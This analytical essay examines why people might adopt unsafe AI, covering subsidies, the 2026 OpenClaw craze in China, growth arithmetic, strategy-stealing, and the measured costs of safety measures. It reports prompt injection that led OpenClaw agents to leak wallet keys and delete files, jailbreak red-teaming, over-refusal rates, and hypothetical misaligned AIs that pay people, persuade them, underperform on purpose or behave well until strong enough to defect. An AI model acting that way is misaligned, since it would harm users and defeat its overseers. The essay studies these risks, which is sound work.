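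A payer who would otherwise spend the money on the same goal can be expected to have a *u* of 1, though that may sound fanatical. With 0.2, he could run an efficient system of his own and get 0.2 of what he wants. If he gives the 0.2 to A's user instead, he gets 0.5, because her budget pays for running the system. He has no reason to pay more than 0.5, because spending 0.5 on his own system would get him just as much.

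The payer needs money, and he has to spend it on people whose choice it will change. Suppose he pays ten users 0.2 each to choose C, but six of them would have chosen it anyway because they overrate its safety. He spends 2 and gets four users to switch, each worth 0.5 to him, so he gains nothing. He also has to make sure users keep their side of the deal, because a user could take the money and keep using A, or supervise C so closely that it diverts very little.

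The deal also doesn't account for harm to everyone else. Suppose each unit of diverted output does 0.8 of damage to other people. Switching from A to C then creates a combined gain of 0.3 for the user and the payer, but does 0.4 of damage to others. The people harmed could together outbid the payer to keep the user on A, but if there are millions of them, each has a good reason to let the others pay.

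### Who could pay?

A wealthy successionist could pay people to use an AI whose goals she admired, but there is no sign that any of the successionists discussed earlier has done this. Garry Tan's investment in Verdon's company supported a founder who is relaxed about succession, but it didn't pay anyone to give up a safer system. Successionists who want a worthy successor would also be choosy about which systems they paid for.

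Christiano's "something" presumably means an AI system with its own resources, since the same essay considers seizing what "unsafe AI and sympathetic humans" control. Such an AI might get its money from earlier users. If C diverts 0.5 per user and a switch costs 0.2, the money from one user could pay for two and a half users in the next round and about six in the round after that. This works only if the system saves what it diverts and can pay people with it. A warehouse system whose goal is full shelves would spend the money on stock straight away.

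So far, AI systems have obtained help and money from people only in limited ways. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, but researchers had to operate the website for it. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, and its human creator looked after the money. Kulveit reported that some GPT-4o personas had persuaded people to give them resources.

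No AI paid anyone to use an unsafe system in any of these cases. Kulveit's report also suggests that an AI might not need to pay people if it can win them over through conversation.

### Trade with misaligned AIs

The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in AI safety, is an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. If somebody paid it a wage, it would do the job well to earn money for paperclips, and both sides would gain despite sharing no values. Optimists see this as a model for living with misaligned AIs. People already trade peacefully with strangers whose goals they don't share, and even a very powerful AI might prefer earning a living to risking a violent takeover, provided the law protected its property.

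Critics point out that humans don't make contracts with farm animals, and that a far more capable AI might see as little reason to bargain with humans. Optimists answer that animals can't make agreements or take part in a legal system, and that societies don't usually rob their old people, who would also be easy victims.

Christiano's third motive causes trouble even if the optimists are right that such AIs would keep the peace. A paperclip maximiser with savings can buy paperclips, or it can pay A's users to switch to another system that diverts its output to paperclips. On the earlier figures, the second option gets it up to two and a half times as many paperclips for the same money. Every deal is voluntary, but more and more of the economy goes into paperclips.

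Most recent proposals for trade with misaligned AIs have people paying the AI. A developer might offer it money or computing time to admit that it is misaligned, stop deliberately underperforming on safety research, or give up on taking over. These deals are meant to reduce danger, while a subsidised trade increases it. Still, some of the obstacles researchers have found to these deals are useful for thinking about cases where the AI pays people.

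The best-known obstacle to deals between developers and AIs is trust. A developer controls almost everything its AI sees, so the AI can't easily tell a real offer from a test. It may also doubt that people will keep a promise for years. A user paid by an AI is in a much better position, because she can check that the money has arrived before she does anything. The AI, in turn, may be able to check that she is running the system. If it pays her monthly, neither has to trust the other much. Small bribes should therefore be easier to arrange than grand bargains. A promise to make her rich after an AI takeover would be worth little, because she couldn't enforce it.

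Authority also matters less when a user adopts an unsafe system than when an AI company tries to make a deal with one. The company can't credibly offer a misaligned AI a share of humanity's future, because it has no right to give that away. A user can install an unsafe program even though she has no right to accept its risks on her neighbours' behalf.

The AI's goals are a more serious obstacle. AIs that want different things have no reason to subsidise each other, and even copies of one model may each care only about their own task. An AI that wants something easy to provide, such as a high score on its current task, may soon have all it wants. The AI most likely to pay is one with open-ended goals that other available systems share. A developer who pays a misaligned AI money that it can spend freely could end up funding these subsidies. This is a reason to let the AI spend the money only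 on harmless things.

### Payers who want something else

A payer may not care about the diverted output. A company may want market share, a local government may want new businesses, and an army may want a weapon before its rival has one. Let *b* be what such a payer gains when somebody uses the system. If *b* is more than 0.2, the payer can pay A's user enough to switch to C, whatever happens to the half of the output that C diverts.

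If engineers make the system safe, so that C's *s* reaches 1, Christiano's payer has nothing left to pay for, but the local government still gets its new businesses and would probably be relieved. One can therefore tell the two kinds of payer apart by asking whether they would keep paying for a safe system that was just as popular.

### OpenClaw in China

In March 2026, local governments in China proposed to subsidise an AI agent called OpenClaw while national agencies were warning people about it. OpenClaw is free and open-source, and the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) explains that it isn't itself an AI model. Users connect it to a model of their choice and to their email, calendar and messaging apps, so that it can do things like answer messages on its own.

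This access also makes it risky. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page, and the agent may follow them when it reads the page. According to Gordon, such tricks have led OpenClaw agents to upload financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Other agents have deleted emails and code.

Chinese users called running the OpenClaw agent "raising a lobster", after its red logo. Baptista (2026) reports in *Shenzhen district backs OpenClaw boom despite growing security concerns* that the technology company Tencent held a free installation session in Shenzhen on 6 March, which attracted everyone from children to retirees. The next day, the city's Longgang district published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a team. Six districts published such drafts within a week, according to Yuqi Cheng (2026)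 in *China's OpenClaw push*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics.

Warnings had begun before the first draft and continued after it:

- Regulators and state media had raised security concerns over the previous month, Baptista reported.
- On 11 March, the National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to a government ministry, issued guidance on OpenClaw's risks, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*.
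- In the same week, officials warned government agencies and state-owned companies not to install it on work devices, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites.
- On 13 March, a national information security centre found serious risks in its design, default settings and plug-ins, as 王 and 郝 (2026), in *一级市场投资人寻找中国版“龙虾*, reported in the *China Securities Journal*. The centre said attackers could take over servers and steal data.

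The day after that last warning, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the agent for visitors for free, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

Not all national bodies urged caution. On 11 March, a state-backed computing platform offered every OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. China Policy describes the central government as tacitly permitting local experiments while remaining cautious about security.

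### How much money was on offer?

News reports gave sums of 2, 5, 10 and 20 million yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million). The figures differ mostly because they come from different districts or different parts of one draft. The largest sum in each of five drafts was:

| District or city | Yuan | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, in Shenzhen | 10 million | Investment in a young one-person company, in return for shares |
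| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | 5 million | Advances in technologies such as robots and automated inspection |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | 10 million | Vouchers for computing |
| Changshu | 6 million | Combined support for founders chosen for talent programmes |
| Xiaoshan, in Hangzhou | 20 million a year | Half the cost of rented computing |

The 2 million figure and one of the 10 million figures come from a draft that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, put out for comment. Gordon calls the 10 million "grants", but the draft describes it as an equity investment. A company could get at most 2 million yuan a year towards buying or building OpenClaw agents. This subsidy would cover at most 40% of the cost, so the company would have to spend at least 5 million yuan to receive all of it. The draft set a separate limit of 2 million yuan for developers who contributed code or built certain applications.

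The 20 million yuan figure comes from Xiaoshan and appears in etnet's *【ＡＩ】杭州蕭山發布OpenClaw支持措施，算力補貼最高2000萬元*. To qualify for it, a company would need to spend 40 million yuan a year on computing, and it is hard to imagine a one-person company doing that. The same draft would have paid only 30% of a small company's bill for using AI models, up to 100,000 yuan a year.

Sources differ on what Hefei's 10 million covers. 王 and 郝 say it is the limit for computing vouchers alone, with up to 1 million more for training data and 2 million for the use of models. Cheng says it is the limit for a package that also includes data and equity. 环球网's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾* lists Changshu's 6 million among many smaller sums. This is probably the "roughly 830,000 dollars" in The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies*.

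An ordinary user stood to gain much less. Longgang promised free installation, for which private engineers charged about 500 yuan ($72), according to Gordon. It also proposed to pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes ready to run the agent. Newcomers to approved communities for one-person companies would get three months of free computing. These savings would help someone who already wanted to try OpenClaw, but they wouldn't compensate a user whose cryptocurrency wallet was emptied.

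### Safety conditions

Wuxi attached conditions to its support. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】無錫擬推12條措施支持OpenClaw部署及開發，最高補貼500萬元* (2026), anyone deploying OpenClaw would first have to get a certificate that it worked with domestic technology. Cloud platforms that offered the agent would have to do more:

- give it only the permissions it needed for a task
- keep it out of folders with sensitive data
- regularly stage mock attacks to test their defences

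Limited permissions are a sensible precaution, because an agent that can't open a folder can't leak what is in it, even if an attacker tricks it. But these rules covered cloud platforms, while many people were installing the agent on their own laptops. The certificate was meant to reduce supply-chain risk, and it would not necessarily stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious web page.

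Changshu proposed to support a service to check the safety of the agent's add-ons. Longgang's ten measures set no security conditions for installing or running the agent, although the public data the district offered developers would have sensitive details removed.

Districts promoted the tool even as national agencies were warning about it. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of these policies simply followed the trend, and that officials had to keep talking about AI or risk looking as if they had fallen behind. Cheng thinks districts used to compete for companies and workers but now also compete over how many agents they host and how much computing those agents use. A district that wins gets the credit, while a data leak would mainly harm the users and people elsewhere whose data they hold. That would make the risk partly an externality, much as it is for a company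 racing its rivals.

### After the craze

By early April, people who had earned money by installing OpenClaw were charging to remove it or to recover files it had deleted, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* reports that a backlash from "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act.

In March, China reportedly had more OpenClaw users than the United States. By September, the US had more copies of the agent running, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). Capelouto quotes a Chinese technology outlet that blamed the agent's difficult setup and the high cost of tokens. Tencent will close its own QClaw assistant on 24 December, citing "business adjustments", according to *Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (TechNode, 2026).

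Longgang accepted comments on its draft until 6 April, and it is unclear whether the district adopted a final version. Other local governments kept subsidising AI, but not OpenClaw in particular. In June, Wuhan said it would soon offer 100 million yuan in computing vouchers, which one-person companies could apply for, according to 钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券*.

Hangzhou's Binjiang district pays 60% of the computing costs of small AI companies under a policy from March. For *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*, 孟, 肖 and 涂 (2026) interviewed two founders who had received the money. One runs a video company that has a core team of eight and spends nearly 90% of its operating budget on computing. If the 60% subsidy applied to all of that computing, it would cut the company's operating costs by more than half. The other, who makes software that drafts bids for contracts, had just received his first voucher, worth slightly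 over 20,000 yuan. Both men praised the scheme, which is to be expected in a local newspaper's report on a local policy.

The subsidies' contribution to the craze is hard to estimate. The crowd at Tencent's session came the day before Longgang published the first draft, so the drafts can't have started it. If high token costs helped to end it, whatever support reached ordinary users wasn't enough to keep them. The episode is better evidence that governments are willing to subsidise a risky system than that their money changed many people's choices.

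### Did the districts want the risk?

OpenClaw was unsafe in the wide sense, because less risky ways to get similar help soon appeared. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese companies released versions that processed data on domestic servers or on the user's own machine. According to DoNews' *openclaw*, Baidu launched a version for businesses on 22 March that ran in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Shenzhen Government Online reports that the city's Futian district ran a "Government Lobster" inside the government's own protected network.

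But no district wanted its residents' agents to leak passwords. The leaked data and deleted files were worth nothing to the people who wrote the subsidies, so in Christiano's terms their *u* was zero or negative. Wuxi wanted the same agent with fewer permissions, and Binjiang now pays for video generators and bid-writing software. An official told Nikkei Asia that her government had frantically promoted the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier and now mostly used a rival, Doubao. These governments switch systems so easily that they are not attached to the goals of any of them.

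This is partly good news, because a safer agent that did as much for local growth could have received the same money, whereas Christiano's payer would refuse to fund it. However, a payer who is indifferent to the risk can do as much harm as one who wants it, and indifferent payers are far more common. Governments and companies already have large budgets for promoting AI, while nobody has yet shown that an AI, or a human sympathiser, is paying for diverted output.

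### AI services sold below cost

Companies can also subsidise a system by charging less than it costs them to run. They might do this to win customers who will pay more later, or to make it harder for rivals to enter the market. The OpenClaw craze offers some evidence of this, but not much.

The state-backed platform's free tokens are the simplest case, since computing always costs something. But the gift was small. After two weeks, the platform's lowest price was 0.1 yuan per million tokens, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】官方降溫之際，國家超算互聯網向OpenClaw用戶免費發1000萬Tokens*, so the 10 million free tokens would have cost 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, at that price. This was well below the market average. It may also have been below cost, but a public platform with idle computers could perhaps sell tokens that cheaply without a loss.

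Free installation may also be a sales strategy rather than a subsidy, since a company can earn the money back on tokens. Liu Pengqi, an investor whom 王 and 郝 interviewed, said that Chinese companies were happy to promote OpenClaw because it made people use more tokens.

DoNews reports that on 4 April Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw and similar tools, and said it hadn't designed the subscriptions for this. An agent that works all day can use far more computing than a person who chats for an hour, for the same monthly fee. Anthropic may therefore have been losing money on some OpenClaw users without intending to subsidise them. We can't tell from the decision how much those users cost, but it suggests that this kind of commercial support can end quickly once the provider no longer gains from it.

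Company accounts can also be misleading. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose models many OpenClaw users could choose, had revenue of $79 million and a net loss of $1.8 billion in 2025, according to Gordon. Its $252 million in research and development spending explains only a small part of the loss. A net loss can include accounting charges and research on future models, so it doesn't show that the company lost money on each token it sold.

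A subsidy for computing can favour riskier systems even when it covers the same share of computing costs for every system. Suppose that B and C need only computing, and that A needs the same computing plus a person who checks its work. Each unit of output costs 1 with B or C and 1.43 with A, including 0.43 for the checker's wages. A 60% subsidy for computing, like Binjiang's, would cut the cost of B and C to 0.4 and the cost of A to 0.83. A's efficiency, which is the cheapest system's cost divided by A's, would fall from 0.7 to 0.48. A user who cared only about her own return would then prefer C, with which she keeps 0.5, although she would have rejected it before the subsidy. If the district also paid 60% of the checker's wages, A's efficiency would stay at 0.7.

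## How large an advantage does unsafe AI need, and how large is it now?

A subsidy that makes an unsafe system half the price of a safe one will win over some users, but most people might still refuse to use it. Christiano argues in his Arbital essay that even a few users could matter. If unsafe systems are much more productive, resources invested in them compound faster than resources invested safely, and humanity's share of influence gradually shrinks. He thought that with a tenfold advantage, even a very small amount of unsafe investment could quickly become a major force in the world unless society reacted strongly.

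### Where Christiano's figure comes from

Christiano estimated that in today's economy, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 every decade. The lower figure is based on average economic growth and the higher one on the return on other investments. He doesn't give the rates he used, but they were probably close to 3.5% a year for growth and 7% for returns, which closely reproduce his results.

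| | From average growth | From returns on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate (inferred) | 3.5% | 7% |
| Ten times that rate | 35% | 70% |
| Growth in a decade | 33 times | about 1,100 times |
| Growth relative to everyone else | 23 times | 545 times |

The third row uses continuous compounding, so 35% a year for ten years gives *e*^3.5, or about 33. (Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not efficiency.) If investors added their earnings only once a year, the results would be about 20 and 200, so the upper figure depends heavily on this choice. The last row allows for the rest of the world's growth over the same decade, which is closer to what Christiano means by relative influence.

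The 545-fold growth is in the ratio of unsafe to other resources, which starts at 1 to 99. The unsafe sector's share starts at 1%, so it can't grow that much. After a decade, the unsafe sector would hold 19% of all resources at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one.

### The size of the gap

Let *x* be the unsafe sector's starting share, *r* the growth rate of everything else, and *k* the unsafe sector's advantage, so that it grows at *k* × *r*. It reaches half of all resources after this many years:

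ln((1 − *x*)/*x*) / (*r* × (*k* − 1))

The table gives the result for a starting share of 1%. It also shows how the gap affects people's willingness to start using an unsafe system. The fourth column is for system C, which diverts half its output. As before, *v* is the value a user puts on a unit of diverted output.

| Advantage of unsafe systems | Efficiency of the safe system | Most diversion a user would accept for her own gain | *v* above which she prefers C | Years from 1% to half |
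|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 9% | 0.82 | 656 or 1,313 |
| 43% (system A) | 0.7 | 30% | 0.4 | 153 or 306 |
| Twofold | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 66 or 131 |
| Tenfold | 0.1 | 90% | −0.8 | 7 or 15 |

With a 10% advantage, a person would choose the unsafe AI only if she strongly sympathised with C's goals or someone paid her at least 0.41. With a tenfold advantage, she would choose it even if she disliked those goals almost as much as she liked her own. A large advantage therefore leads more people to use unsafe AI and makes each of them matter more.

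It also makes near-universal restraint much less useful. If 99 out of every 100 unsafe investors were persuaded to stop, the unsafe sector would start with 0.01% of resources instead of 1%. A tenfold advantage would still take it to half of all resources in 15 or 29 years, only twice as long as if it had started with 1%.

The times in the first row, which run to centuries, may be too long because they assume that the economy keeps growing at today's pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against AI raising growth to about ten times what is typical in today's richest economies. If everything else grew at 35% or 70% a year, a sector with a 10% advantage would go from 1% to half of the economy in about 130 or 66 years.

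Christiano describes one scenario in which a large efficiency gap might do little harm. If AI went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks, the first developer could take over before anyone caught up. A system with a tenth of its potential efficiency might then need ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a rival were close behind. He doesn't think this scenario is likely.

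### Would a better system really grow ten times as fast?

The calculation treats a productivity advantage as a growth advantage. This works if AI does nearly everything and its owners can always buy more of the same system with their earnings. But suppose AI is 30% of a firm's costs, and an unsafe system does the same work for a tenth of the price. The firm's total costs fall by only 27%, so it gets 37% more for its money, not ten times as much. At that rate, its sector would need roughly 180 or 355 years to go from 1% to half.

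*Explosive growth from AI automation* considers several such limits on growth, including tasks that are hard to automate, customers who prefer things made by people, and regulation. A sector growing at 70% a year would also soon need more land, electricity and customers than it could find at existing prices. These limits weaken as AI takes over more of the work, so the tenfold calculation applies better to a highly automated economy than to the present one.

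### Who gets the growth?

Fast growth is a safety problem only if it serves the AI system's own goals. If a system were ten times better and perfectly loyal to its users, they would get rich. That might be bad for everyone else, but it wouldn't reduce human influence as a whole.

A partly safe system can make its users richer while also gathering resources for its own goals. Suppose that the most efficient systems return 10% a year, that people reinvest everything they keep, and that B keeps diverting a fifth of what its users' resources earn. The wealth of A's users then grows at 7% a year and that of B's users at 8%. After 50 years, A's users have 33 times what they started with and B's have 55 times. But if B reinvests what it diverts at the full 10%, its own pool reaches 94 times its users' starting wealth, and the users control only 37% of the combined total.

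Whether the users should mind depends on what B can buy with the pool. If B spends it on stock for a warehouse, nothing compounds and the users have lost a fifth of their income. If B buys land, computers or political influence, the users' smaller share matters, because these things give power over other people.

The example also assumes that B keeps serving its users as it grows. Christiano has described systems that behave well until they are strong enough to misbehave, such as an automated corporation that "may just take the money and run". The economist Robin Hanson quotes that passage and rejects Christiano's fear in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. If Christiano is right, users' rising wealth is poor evidence that they will keep it.

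### Taxing or seizing the returns

A government could slow the unsafe sector's growth by taxing it. If unsafe systems earn *k* times the returns of safe ones, the tax would have to take 1 − 1/*k* of those returns to stop the sector's share from growing. This is about 9% for a 10% advantage and 90% for a tenfold one. People routinely pay taxes of 9%, but under a 90% tax, the wealth of an owner who hid her income or moved abroad would grow ten times as fast as that of an owner who paid.

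Officials would also have to know which systems were unsafe. If they couldn't tell, they could tax all returns at the same rate, but a 50% tax would only double the time the unsafe sector needed to reach half.

Seizing unsafe AI's resources outright would be easier while it was small. With a tenfold advantage, its share of the economy would grow from 1% to 10% in about four or eight years, and a government might spend that long debating whether there was a problem.

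### Can safe AI copy what works?

A productivity advantage also has to last. If unsafe systems were ten times as productive for two years and safe ones then caught up, the unsafe sector's share would rise from 1% to about 2% or 3% and stay there. If the advantage lasted five years, the share would reach about 5% or 19%.

Developers of a safe system can catch up with an unsafe one when its advantage comes from something a safe system can also use, such as a better chip or algorithm. When the advantage comes from leaving out a precaution, they can copy it only by making their own system less safe.

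Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers what would happen if safe AI could always keep up with unsafe AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI. Humans would therefore keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

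How large an advantage unsafe AI needs depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. The influence must be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can start planning for them now, while humans need money, technology and territory that they can use for whatever they decide on later. "Stealing" is a game theory term. Humans can match the AI's strategy without seeing its plan, as long as their safe AI is as good at finding such plans.

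The assumption amounts to setting *k* to 1 in the formula above, so that the unsafe share stays constant. Christiano thinks it isn't strictly true but is close enough to be useful, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI that is also aligned. Building a very smart AI would then be a good strategy for anyone who shared its goals and a bad one for everyone else.

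Other failures could happen even if engineers solved that problem:

- An AI that doesn't need living humans could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't credibly make the same threat.
- A group with 1% of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half.
- Some values may be easier to argue for than others, so their supporters could win people over in ways that nobody else could match.
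- People spend much of their wealth on living well now, while an AI might invest everything in the future.

Christiano suggests that if humans devoted only a tenth of their resources to the future, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority could perhaps recover by taxing savers. That is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and reinvest all it earns. If they spend part of their returns every year, the AI's share keeps growing. An AI with no productivity advantage that reinvested its full 7% return in a world growing at 3.5% would increase its share from 1% to half in about 130 years.

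### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged the assumption in an exchange below Christiano's essay. He suggested that it was a goal, since alignment research would have to make it true. His main objection was that an AI which defers to its user's wishes will also defer to her mistakes. An unaligned AI can plan decades ahead with superhuman skill, while a deferential one may have to wait for its user to recognise which resources are worth having.

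Christiano answered that if a user expects her rivals' resources to be more useful than her own, her AI would clearly serve her better by doing what the rivals are doing. Dai replied that knowing this may not help. In a chess game against a superhuman program, for example, you may know that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't stop it without handing every move to your own program that plays only to win. Christiano's answer therefore works only if the user can hand over the planning and still control what it produces, and he and Dai didn't agree on whether one system could allow both.

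In the same exchange, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The strategy-stealing argument doesn't cover people who don't want to compete with unsafe AI. Someone who misjudges a system, or admires its goals, moves her resources from the 99% to the 1%, and this shift doesn't depend on compounding.

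Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for other researchers, agreed that if people have solved alignment and hold 99% of resources, they will probably keep them. But he questioned that starting point, because he usually worried about scenarios in which people deploy AI without having solved alignment. In those scenarios, he expected unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

### What misuse filters cost

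Some disadvantages of safety measures can already be measured, most clearly for classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype, and none found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

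An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary conversations, a statistically insignificant increase. Anthropic called the added cost minimal at the time. A paper on its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), acknowledges that computing costs and refusals had limited how far the company could deploy the system.

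The successor uses much less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an intermediate step, a classifier that examined questions and answers together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute use by 50%. The engineers then added a first check that uses very little compute. It monitors the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check.

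| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Efficiency, counting only computing | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The two figures for the later version come from different models, so there may be no single product that had both. But the overhead fell by more than 90% within about a year, and testers had not found a universal jailbreak for the new version after 1,700 hours. Some monitoring adds more overhead, such as the checks that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach, which add about 20%.

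Safeguards can also place a large burden on a few users even when the average burden is small. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it released Fable 5 knowing that many legitimate biology questions would go to a less capable model instead. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that this restriction was necessary to offer the model to everyone else. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a later classifier that more often flags harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms from its safeguards on research into advanced language models.

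Some users pay for these errors. According to Anthropic's support pages, it charges for requests blocked before any answer in three categories, including biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These categories had the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. For a biologist whose work keeps triggering the filter, the performance lost to safety is the difference between Fable 5 and the weaker model, which could be far more than 1%.

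### What safety training costs

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but this can make it worse at other tasks. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought in one data set and long reasoning in the other.

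| Model | Average accuracy on maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long-reasoning refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but erased everything it had gained from learning to reason. The long refusals lowered its reasoning score by 7 points and roughly halved its harmful answers. With the long refusals, a second model lost only 1 point on a science test, while a third lost 8 points and became no safer.

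Huang and colleagues suspected that the second model lost so little because its training examples resembled its own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Its method rewrites the safety examples in the style of the model being trained. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the short refusals, while keeping the model about as safe. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from unsuitable data, which developers can fix.

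Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning at once. Whenever a safety update would worsen the model's reasoning, they remove the part of the update responsible. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while the average score for maths, coding and knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. One coding score fell more, from 39.8 to 33.7.

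The training also made the model too cautious, raising its refusals of harmless test requests from 5% to 48%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the rate fell to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests slipped from 99 to 96. A model trained with an older method refused only 2% of the harmless test requests but was much less safe. These requests were deliberately worded to sound dangerous ("how do I kill a process on my computer?" would be typical), so these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% for everyday conversations.

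### What readable reasoning costs

Developers can also read a reasoning model's written steps to catch it planning something harmful. This works only if people can understand the steps and the model actually uses them to reach its answer. Meeting these conditions could reduce the model's performance, since a person who accepts only reasoning she can follow may have to reject some correct reasoning.

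There is little evidence on how much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning easy to monitor. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only to get correct answers lowered its legibility score by 2.1 points, while training it only to reason faithfully raised the score by 1.5. So the two aims conflict, but not by much. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor without any special effort. But the gains were much smaller when the training problems were hard, and models were harder to monitor on difficult questions.

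Both studies measure how readable the reasoning is, but neither estimates what developers would have to give up to keep it readable. If reasoning does become less readable as problems get harder, developers of the most capable systems would probably have to give up the most.

### When safety makes a system more useful

The gap can also be negative, meaning the safer system is the better product. *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports that its safety training raised accuracy on school-level maths problems by about 4% over a model without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data. The method had only a marginal effect on general ability and needed no new algorithms. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces performance only slightly and is easy to add.

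Some apparent gains may have other causes. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 92.8 to 93.1 on one maths test, but its training included maths problems. When they left out the general reasoning data, the score fell to 90.6. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, notes that studies of the "alignment tax" measure different things. It recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

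A negative gap is most plausible when the safety measure benefits the user. A programmer would probably pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete her files. A filter that stops her from learning how to make a nerve agent protects other people, and at best she won't notice it.

### Why today's figures may be a poor guide

None of these studies measures the gap Christiano had in mind. He was concerned with systems far more capable than today's, which might pursue their own goals while doing most of the world's work. The classifiers stop people from misusing a model, and safety training mostly teaches it to refuse. A developer could do both for 1% and still not know how to make a superhuman system loyal.

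The cost advantage of unsafe AI could also grow quickly, without anyone inventing a more dangerous system, if safety keeps depending on people. Suppose an AI does a job for 1 and a person checks the work for 0.43, as with system A. The safe system then costs 1.43 times as much as the unsafe one. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper and the person's wages stay the same, the safe system costs 0.53 and the unsafe one 0.1, so the safe system costs 5.3 times as much. If the AI becomes a hundred times cheaper, the safe system costs 44 times as much.

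If AI became a hundred times cheaper, the person could check only a hundredth as much of the work to keep A's efficiency at 0.7. The later classifiers work in a similar way, using a check that needs little compute to decide which exchanges get one that needs more. For a system with goals of its own, the first check would have to pick out the few actions that matter, even if the system was trying to hide them.

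## Why do these motives make safety standards hard to agree and keep?

If engineers can't make a safe system as cheap as an unsafe one, people can still agree not to use the unsafe one. A safety standard is a rule, voluntary or legal, that AI systems must meet before anyone builds, releases or uses them. Each of Christiano's three motives makes such a rule harder to agree on or keep for a different reason, so a negotiator who misreads the motive may offer something that doesn't address it.

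### Wanting a rule and breaking it

In the earlier example of ten firms, each gets 0.7 if they all use A and 0.6 if they all use B, so every firm would vote to ban B. But once the other nine comply, a firm that goes back to B gets 0.78, so someone who cares only about private return can sincerely want the ban and still break it.

Someone who shares an unsafe system's values may not want the rule at all. Suppose she puts a *v* of 1 on what C does with its diverted output, so that C is worth 1 to her and A only 0.7. She loses 0.3 if C is banned. The ten firms also lost something by giving up B, but each gained more than it lost because the others gave it up too. She is worse off with every new signatory, because less of what she values gets done when other people stop using C, so she and the others have no common gain to bargain over.

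The others could pay her to accept the ban. If the half that C diverts does 0.4 of damage to them, they could offer her anything from 0.3, the least she would accept, to 0.4. But then anybody could claim to admire C and ask for the same payment. And if her *v* were 1.5, she would want at least 0.55, which is more than the 0.4 the ban is worth to them.

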